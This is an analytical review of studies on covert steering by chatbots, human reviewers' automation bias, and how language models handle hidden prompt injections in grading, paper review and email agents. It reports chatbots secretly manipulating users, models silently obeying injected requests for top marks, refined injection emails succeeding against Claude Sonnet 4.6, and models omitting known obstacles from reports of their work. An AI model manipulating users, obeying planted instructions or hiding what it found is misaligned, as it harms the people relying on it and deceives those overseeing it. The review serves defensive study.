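In chatbot advertising, people can see promoted content without recognising why it is there. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

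Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment, described in *GenAI Advertising*, with a chatbot they built to work products into its answers. They split 179 people into three groups, which saw no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a disclosure. Participants generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as ads. Even among those shown the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads, and very few people clicked on it. People also found answers with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

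Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, also measured what people chose. In two experiments, 2,012 participants picked an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People using the search engine picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot promoted those books, people picked one 61.2% of the time.

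Most participants did not detect the promotion. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%. Labelling books as "Sponsored" did not significantly change what people chose.

Hidden instructions are unlabeled, so the concealed version is the closer comparison. But 61.2% is not an estimate of what an injected web page could achieve, because the researchers controlled the chatbot's own instructions, while an outside seller would first have to get the model to follow the injection.

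People can sometimes resist steering they haven't recognised. *Just Ask for a Table* studied chatbots whose operator nudges them to recommend a sponsored flight that costs about twice as much. A short request for a table stopped twelve models from recommending the sponsored flight. Someone who always asks for a comparison would get some protection without knowing that sponsored answers exist. This might not work against hidden instructions, which could also change the figures in the table.

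### Assistants with a hidden aim

People may forgive advertising more easily than advice meant to harm them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss made-up financial or emotional dilemmas with one of three assistants. The first was neutral. The second secretly aimed to steer them toward a harmful choice, such as an excessive purchase or blaming themselves for a conflict. The third had the same kind of aim and also had a set of established psychological tactics.

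The researchers did not ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some people mentioned signs of one in their feedback:

| Decision | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The differences for emotional decisions were not statistically significant. With roughly 39 people in each group, 28.9% is only about 11 people. The true share who felt suspicious is probably higher, since people don't volunteer every doubt. The figures for the neutral assistant give a rough false alarm rate, which most of these experiments lack, and they suggest that people seldom complained of steering when there was none.

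In the financial tasks, about twice as many people became suspicious of the manipulative assistant with tactics as of the one without, but the two did about the same amount of harm. People switched to a harmful option in 59.6% of cases with tactics, 61.4% without them and 28.3% with the neutral assistant. The last two figures are 62.3% and 35.8% in the paper's abstract, but the pattern is the same. These are group averages, so people who grew suspicious may still have chosen better than the rest. Most people who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful, including 87% of those who talked to the one without tactics in the financial tasks.

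Influence may be even harder to recognise when an AI helps people write. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* cites 2023 work by Jakesch and colleagues showing that an opinionated writing assistant can shift the views people express. A writer who accepts a suggested phrase considers the resulting text her own and has no separate AI answer to distrust.

### What warnings change

If people rarely recognise steering, software could point it out. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Each person saw 28 replies, and in 10 of them the chatbot followed scripted instructions to manipulate the user. For example, it might flatter the user, or describe one hotel warmly and its rival in one plain sentence. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative.

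The researchers split the participants into five groups of 30. The control group got no help. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. For the other two groups, an animated dog barked during the conversation when software detected a manipulation. One group could dismiss this alert, and the other had to write a response before continuing.

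| Group | Manipulative replies flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alert they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alert requiring a response | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The differences in flagging were not statistically significant, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Only the dismissible alert significantly reduced how often people followed the suggestions. The alert's effect was clearest in the hotel choice, because one hotel had a lower rating and a higher price. Half of the control group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible alert.

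The alert seems to have helped people resist manipulation. It doesn't seem to have helped them recognise it, but flags are a poor measure of recognition in the alert groups, because someone who has just watched a cartoon dog bark at a reply may see no point in flagging it again. The control group's 3.7% may also understate recognition. Nobody had told these participants what counted as manipulation, and when asked afterwards how present it had been, they gave an average of 3.5 on a 7-point scale, which is higher than people who were sure that nothing was wrong would have answered.

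The 71.7% figure also doesn't measure how well the manipulation worked, because no group received the same suggestions without the manipulation. In eight of the ten cases, participants accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion may be good even if it follows a compliment.

Nearly a third of the software's alerts were false, if the script is taken as the standard. For each person who saw alerts, it flagged about four of the 18 replies that the script had left neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of replies without seeing the script, and each found manipulation in only 2% of the neutral ones. The paper doesn't report how often participants wrongly flagged neutral replies, because it counts only their flags on manipulative ones. It also measures compliance only with manipulative suggestions, so it can't rule out that the alerts made people warier of all advice, including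 good advice.

Requiring a written response showed no clear benefit over the dismissible alert. This is discouraging for the proposal in *First Impressions* that AI summaries should prompt users to reflect on how the AI has influenced them. But groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

People who recognised manipulation did not reliably resist it. Participants most often flagged replies in which the chatbot claimed human memories or feelings, but they still followed 73% of the suggestions in those replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 2024 shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues, in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

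A more detailed warning had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled each manipulative reply and let users open an explanation of the tactic and the aim behind it.

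Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a statement was from 0 to 100. Without DISARM, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with DISARM. Disclosure therefore changed beliefs as well as awareness, although some people may have reported a smaller change because the labels made the purpose of the study obvious.

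DISARM affected people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions more than their intention to act on its advice. Trust averaged 5.0 out of 7 without DISARM and 3.5 with it, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for intention to act. Many DISARM users kept cooperating with the chatbot. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, though these figures include messages sent before the first warning.

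DISARM's labels were more reliable than any real warning is likely to be, because the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. An attacker who hides an instruction in a document will not disclose the tactics, so software would have to identify them from the text, the approach that failed here.

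### When covert influence is weak

Covert steering does not always work. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the chatbot twice favoured one named option over another, as it did with the hotels. Across all five groups, including those with warnings, participants chose the favoured option only 29% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that choosing between two named options may have made it easier to question the slanted description.

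Firm opinions may also protect people, but the DISARM experiment barely tested this. Smith and colleagues offered participants topics on which they had expressed low belief and little confidence, so the 15.3-point shift may overstate how far the same chatbot could move a settled view.

Someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar contract has no firm opinion that would make her harder to steer, so she is more like those participants. A manipulated grade can affect a student without changing anyone's mind. If the teacher copies the 9 into the records without reading the essay, the student gets the 9 whatever the teacher would have thought of the essay.

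## Why trained reviewers miss errors in AI output

Most people in those experiments were ordinary users doing everyday tasks. Professionals might catch more, because a teacher marking an essay or a doctor checking a letter knows the subject and is responsible for the result. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in AI output, or in advice they attributed to an AI, and measuring how professionals responded. None of these studies used hidden instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about injection.

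*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when someone misses a deadline that an AI left out of a summary. They make commission errors when they accept the machine's wrong advice, as when a teacher accepts an inflated grade of 9. The paper cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which faulty decision software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

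### No correct version to compare

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment with 20 primary care doctors in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors failed to correct it, and only one doctor corrected all four.

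A doctor in this position has the patient's message and a single draft. To notice a missing warning, she has to work out what a good reply would include, and a well-written draft gives her little reason to do that. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. That view is understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but it shows how good drafts can lend credibility to bad ones.

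The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for a reply. It counted the errors that remained after editing, so a doctor who had doubts but left the draft unchanged would count as having missed the error. No group had a correct reply to compare with the draft, so the study can't show how much having one would have mattered.

In an experiment reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), some trainee teachers saw an AI's recommended teaching plan first, while others chose their own plan and reasons before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, those who had decided first were less likely to copy it and more often agreed with the experts. The paper suggests that their own answer gave them something to compare with the AI's, but it also mentions other possible explanations, such as deeper thought about the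 case or commitment to a first answer.

### Fluent reasons

People may also accept a wrong answer because it is well written. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who studies AI-drafted replies to patients, said in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that none of the studies it found had tested this explanation directly.

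The nearest evidence comes from trials in which doctors received wrong advice from a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

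If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the fall in those cases was about twice the average. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other doctors, rather than because the errors misled the doctors who saw them. The trial also didn't vary how well the advice was written.

Asking the AI for its reasons may not help reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The teacher with the inflated 9 would probably get a misleading explanation, because chatbots that followed a hidden instruction usually gave reasons that fitted the false mark.

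### A suggested score pulls the reviewer's own

Even a bare score can mislead an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating for each one and believed that it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

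| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. As in the Pakistani trial, part of the difference may come from how much the correct suggestions helped.

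Psychologists call this pull anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. One way to measure it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final mark − own first mark) ÷ (AI's mark − own first mark)

A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the AI's mark, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 5 out of 12 and the manipulated mark is 9. She would settle on 6.2 with a weight of 0.3, or about 7.2 with a weight of 0.54. On the scale in *When AI Is Fooled*, either mark would turn a satisfactory essay into a good one. The student would still have gained from the hidden line, even though the teacher might feel she had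 firmly corrected the AI's mark.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. The advice improved accuracy overall, so moving towards it was often sensible. But in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led the expert to change an assessment they had got right alone. The 7% can't be compared with the two thirds of faulty drafts that doctors missed, because it excludes cases where the expert would have been wrong anyway.

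In the largest study of suggested grades, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark an exercise with five answers. Each teacher saw a list stating which answers were correct and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one.

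A teacher who accepted the suggested 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.6 points if it came from an AI and 1.4 if it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, they were off by 1.8 and 1.9 points respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper says at one point that teachers fully corrected overly generous AI marks, but the 1.8-point average contradicts this.

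A hidden request for a top mark makes the AI's mark too high, so the second result is more relevant. The teachers weren't especially deferential to generous AI marks, but their own marks were still far from the fair one, which they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the study can't show how much of the remaining gap was due to anchoring. Some teachers may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points.

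The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. A school that chose its most technically confident staff to supervise an AI marker wouldn't necessarily get the most sceptical ones.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

Errors were common in most of these experiments, but real injections are usually rare, and people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory result, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

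Experts at work also appear to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven had been visible.

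The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two conditions also differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved.

Rarity seems to affect people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. This shift in the evidence needed wasn't significantly smaller for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, which may mean that researchers published striking results more readily.

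A teacher who has marked hundreds of essays without finding a hidden instruction may similarly dismiss an odd comment as an ordinary chatbot error. But searching an image differs from judging a paragraph, and no study in the meta-analysis involved AI-written text. The effect was also stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Teachers get no such feedback about manipulated grades, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

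### Checking uses up the time saved

An AI draft saves time only if checking it is quicker than doing the work. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds was 7% of the response time, that implies a reply took a little under five minutes. A clinician who spent 20 seconds looking something up in the patient's record would lose that saving. The Dartmouth researchers, who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, concluded that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing replies from scratch. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the unused ones still added to their reading.

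People in a hurry rely on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts a time limit for half of the images, and under the limit the experts gave more weight to the AI's figure. Wrong advice didn't overturn correct judgements more often, but when it did, the errors were larger. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people are more likely to defer when an output is hard to verify, as an essay mark is.

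### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

Researchers who plant an error have to choose one that everyone agrees is wrong, because otherwise they couldn't score the answers. An attacker who hides an instruction wants the reader to believe the result, and can aim for one that is arguable, such as a recommendation for the applicant who would "fit in" better. A reader can't look up whether a paper deserved a 6 or a 7 the way a doctor can look up a dose.

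An attacker can also choose which cases to corrupt. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes may affect both strong and weak essays, but a student who hides a request for a top mark probably doubts he would earn one. This sometimes helps the reviewer, because inflated marks stand out more on weak essays.

The studies probably made errors easier to detect by including so many. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafted replies, half of the cases for the doctors who received wrong advice, and every exercise in the Greek study. By comparison, at least 1% of résumés on one hiring platform contained hidden text. But injections can be clumsy, and a chatbot reply containing the phrase "updated instruction" is easier to catch than one that omits a side effect. The miss rates for planted errors therefore can't simply be applied to injected outputs.

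Professionals may also be less suggestible at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's text directly. But the result doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong statement from the chatbot.

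### Ways of reviewing that help

The trainee teachers' results support making reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. ICML already suggests this order to its reviewers. But a teacher who follows it has to mark every essay herself, so the AI becomes a second opinion and saves her little or no time. An exam board could reduce this work by having teachers mark a random sample first and investigating large differences between their marks and the AI's. That could reveal a widespread problem but would miss most individual cheats. Marking first also doesn't remove anchoring if the teacher can move her mark towards the AI's afterwards.

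An easier measure is to direct attention to particular claims, for example by requiring a recruiter to find each skill in the CV before accepting a recommendation. There is less evidence for this. Goulas and colleagues gave teachers a list of the correct answers, and many of the teachers' marks were still wrong, so supplying the facts isn't enough. Requiring the teachers to go through the list might have worked better, but the researchers didn't do this.

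Software can also flag outputs that deserve reviewers' attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour was based on the average rating three other models gave the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

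This requires three more model runs per case, which cost little compared with a doctor's time. But it can fail against hidden instructions. If the other models read the same essay, they also receive the hidden line, and some may follow it, in which case the teacher would see a green light beside the inflated 9.

General warnings about AI errors are easy to give. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of people who had received information about AI errors later said they had detected some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't received it. But a teacher has to judge each essay individually, and can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which essays it got wrong.

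The last approach is to plant problems so that reviewers see them more often. Airports in many countries project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell screeners when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. The researchers then added 50 images and revealed the right answer after each one. For about half the students, every added image contained a T, and for the others, half of the added images did. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they had without the added images, with no significant rise in false alarms.

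However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. Students who had to look for both T and O improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the test images, and showed little evidence of improvement on a letter that never appeared in them. Teachers who practised on harsh comments beside high marks might therefore get better at noticing those, but not at noticing a plausible comment beside a 9. The method may also have drawbacks. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier version, which used bursts of common targets, also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image, though a second reader is expensive.

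An exam board could try this by mixing some manipulated grades for old essays into each teacher's pile. It would have to keep them out of the real records, as Evans and colleagues did with their inserted mammograms, and tell teachers which ones they had missed. The extra essays would take time to mark, but the board would learn how often its own teachers notice those manipulations. If it also inserted clean grades, it would learn how often they raise false alarms.

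## What models do when they meet a hidden instruction, and whether they say so

The case for relying on better models depends on how rarely they follow hidden instructions, and researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of grades and reviews. The tests directly measure how models behave, but they are only indirect evidence about whether people notice, because no teachers or reviewers read the results.

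### The Wharton grading trials

Wanjura and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, ran the largest test on grades. They had each model score 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers from 0 to 2 on five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. They set up the grading so that most scores fell near the middle, which left room for an injection to raise them.

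The injection told the model to give full marks. It was a single sentence or a long paragraph, and the researchers put it at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Including the unaltered paper, that made seven conditions, and each model graded each paper ten times in each.

The injections raised scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average across the three leading models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro). That is roughly a quarter of a mark out of 10, which few teachers would worry about. But Gemini 3 Pro's scores for research papers rose by more than 10 points when the long injection came at the beginning or in the middle. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed in any condition. GPT-4o mini, the older and smaller model, gave nearly 20 points more on average, or almost two marks.

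The models also wrote comments, which almost never mentioned the injection. The three leading models mentioned it in 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to influence, did so in 0.1%. Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did so in 2.6–2.8%, and GPT-4o mini never did. A school that chose the most resistant of these graders would therefore have been told about almost none of its students' attempts.

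The models mentioned the short injection in 2.3% of trials and the long one in 0.6%. The long one ended by asking the model not to mention it, so some models may have refused to give the marks it requested but still kept quiet about it. The trials can't separate the effect of asking for silence from the effect of length. The seven conditions differed only in the injection, so they don't show how many injections the models would have reported if a teacher had asked them to.

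### A sound grade and no warning

When a model ignores a hidden instruction without mentioning it, the teacher gets the same result as if the student had been honest, with no warning that the instruction was there. She would also get no warning if the model obeyed the instruction and wrote a plausible comment. Wanjura and colleagues likewise warn against treating silent resistance as detection.

If ten students in a year group each hid a line in their essays and the model mentioned each line with a probability of 1.4%, their teacher would have a 13% chance of hearing about at least one. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate, the chance would be about 1%.

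The student loses nothing by trying and can use the same line in the next essay. The school doesn't know that its current model is what stops the line from working. If it switches to something like GPT-4o mini to save money, the line may start to work, and the school will have no record of earlier attempts that could explain why weak students are suddenly doing well. Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another model check the graders' transcripts when the stakes are high.

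In Khodayari and colleagues' test on real web pages, commercial models pointed out the injected instruction in 25% of runs. This may be easier when summarising than when grading, because an odd instruction is part of the page a summariser has to describe, whereas a grader only has to justify a mark.

Asking the model to report what it finds probably matters more. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave two models about 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public contest. They told the models to summarise the emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, flagged 89.8% of the injections. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist injections, flagged 54.6%. Neither model carried out any of the injected requests.

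An ordinary open model reported nine in ten injections when asked to. Training it to resist injections made it report fewer of them, without making it any safer on this test. The researchers suggest that such training can discourage a model from engaging with outside text at all, even to report on it. They compared only one pair of models, and a company could presumably train a model both to resist injections and to report them. But a buyer who looks only at how well a model resists injections would not see that these two differ in how often they report them.

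### Newer models are not always harder to influence

If resistance improved steadily, schools and conferences could simply wait for the next model. The reviewing experiment in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* shows that it depends on the company. Among papers that a model had scored below 8 in its clean review, Li and colleagues found that a hidden request for praise raised these shares of scores:

| Model | Version from | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
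|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 20.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 75.6% |

OpenAI's models became much harder to influence, but Google's fast, cheap models did not improve in eleven months. Many of the score increases were large. Across all the conferences, Gemini 3 Flash raised 71% of its low-scored papers to 8 or more, while GPT-5.4 did this for fewer than 2%.

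The low figures may overstate the injection's effect. The study compared one clean review of each paper with one injected review, and some scores would probably have risen in a second clean review too. Injected reviews by resistant models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 also contained fewer negative cues. This could mean that the injection softened the prose without raising the score, which would be hard for anyone to notice, but it could also be ordinary variation between two reviews.

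A resistance figure also applies only to the wording the researchers tried. When they varied the request on Gemini 3 Flash, its wording mattered more than its position or how often they repeated it, and the strongest version almost completely controlled the score.

The models had to return a summary, strengths, weaknesses, a rating and a confidence score in a fixed format, with no field for a warning. A model that recognised the injection would have had to report it as a weakness of the paper, as GPT-4o mini did in Bonifazi and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who builds a reviewing tool could easily add a field for suspicious text.

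*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports far less resistance. In 5,600 experiments on NeurIPS and ICLR papers from before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. This study counted how often the chatbot followed an instruction, while the Wharton team measured how far the average mark moved. Both results can be true, because a chatbot can follow a request for a warmer review without raising the score.

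The kind of request may also matter. Torrielli and colleagues point out that organisers can use hidden instructions to plant markers in reviews. A harmless phrase doesn't conflict with the reviewer's request, so a model may be less likely to refuse it than a demand for full marks. ICML's planted phrases worked on most models. However, Torrielli and colleagues also report that injections reliably changed accept-or-reject recommendations, so harmless requests can't explain the whole gap. Differences in the models and the wording probably explain much of the rest.

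### The quiz with a sixth problem

A small experiment in November 2026 found the opposite of silent resistance. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but its PDF contained extra text that only software would read. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

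Some of the hidden text was obviously out of place in a quiz. It included requests for any AI to identify itself, produce a cryptographic signature and include a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of them. But the hidden text also included a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, which both assistants solved correctly.

Both also told the user about the hidden problem. Claude wrote in its answer sheet that the sixth problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex also disclosed this and said it was treating notes addressed to AI as part of the document, not as instructions, but it still solved the problem.

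Howard is concerned that the hidden text changed what the assistants treated as their job, even though they recognised that something was wrong. They did fail to resist it, but for a teacher this failure may be more useful than the Wharton models' silence, because she can delete the sixth answer in a few seconds and now knows that the file contains text she can't see. Howard ran each version once per assistant, so the four answer sheets show only that this can happen.

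### What the companies report about their latest models

Most of the models in these studies are no longer their makers' best, and newer models resist hidden instructions much better in the companies' own tests. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5's result on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark as the best yet recorded, and Opus 5 beat it the following month. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 test scenarios where Opus 5 controlled a web browser.

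Google has reported even lower attack success rates. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) gives 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon on Gray Swan's benchmark and zero for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google first offered only to a group of cyber defenders. These rates are comparable with Anthropic's only if the attackers had the same number of attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called that model's resistance "world class" but complained that many scores in Google's safety report were impossible to interpret.

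Indirect attacks should be tested separately because they succeeded much more often than direct ones in OpenAI's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in emails, files and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. The rates for the two other GPT-5.6 models were 3.32% and 2.94%.

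These percentages don't measure warnings, so a model could score zero on every test without ever telling a user about an attempt. There are some signs of better reporting. Claude Opus 5 revealed the hidden instruction in Aiersilan and colleagues' assignment test, and The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists notices to users among the protections around Gemini. But newer models don't necessarily report more. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. That finding concerns ordinary tasks, not injections, but a model also has to choose to mention a hidden instruction.

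Very low attack success rates also call for caution, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Likewise, a score of zero on an injection benchmark does not establish that a model will resist injections in other settings.

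### Whether resistance can ever be complete

Howard's assistants refused the strange requests and accepted the one that looked like an ordinary quiz question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this weakness is permanent. Most defences try to stop models from following instructions in outside material, but many legitimate tasks depend on that material. For example, an employee's email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends much more on whether that claim is true than on whether it counts as an instruction, and the email alone can't establish that it is true.

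Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the AI agent. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has invented it. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both:

chance of refusing a genuine request = 1 − *p*

chance of paying a fraudulent one = *p*

The two error rates always add up to 1. A more suspicious agent pays fewer frauds but refuses more honest employees, and training cannot reduce both error rates unless the agent gets more information.

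The researchers set up an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. They had another model write emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, revising them after each failure. Across 150 scenarios, with up to 45 emails for each, the attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Emails written without these revisions had succeeded in under 1% of cases. The revised emails, unchanged, also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking model knew the assistant's instructions, which a real attacker often would not, and newer models may do better.

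In one example from this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the claim of approval in the original email as a prompt injection. When it read the refined version, it accepted a forged message as the user's own, said she had "explicitly stated" her approval, and did not warn her.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge limits to the argument and don't consider defences futile. The proof doesn't establish that two indistinguishable situations will always exist, and an agent can often get more information by checking the sender's identity, consulting a record or asking the user.

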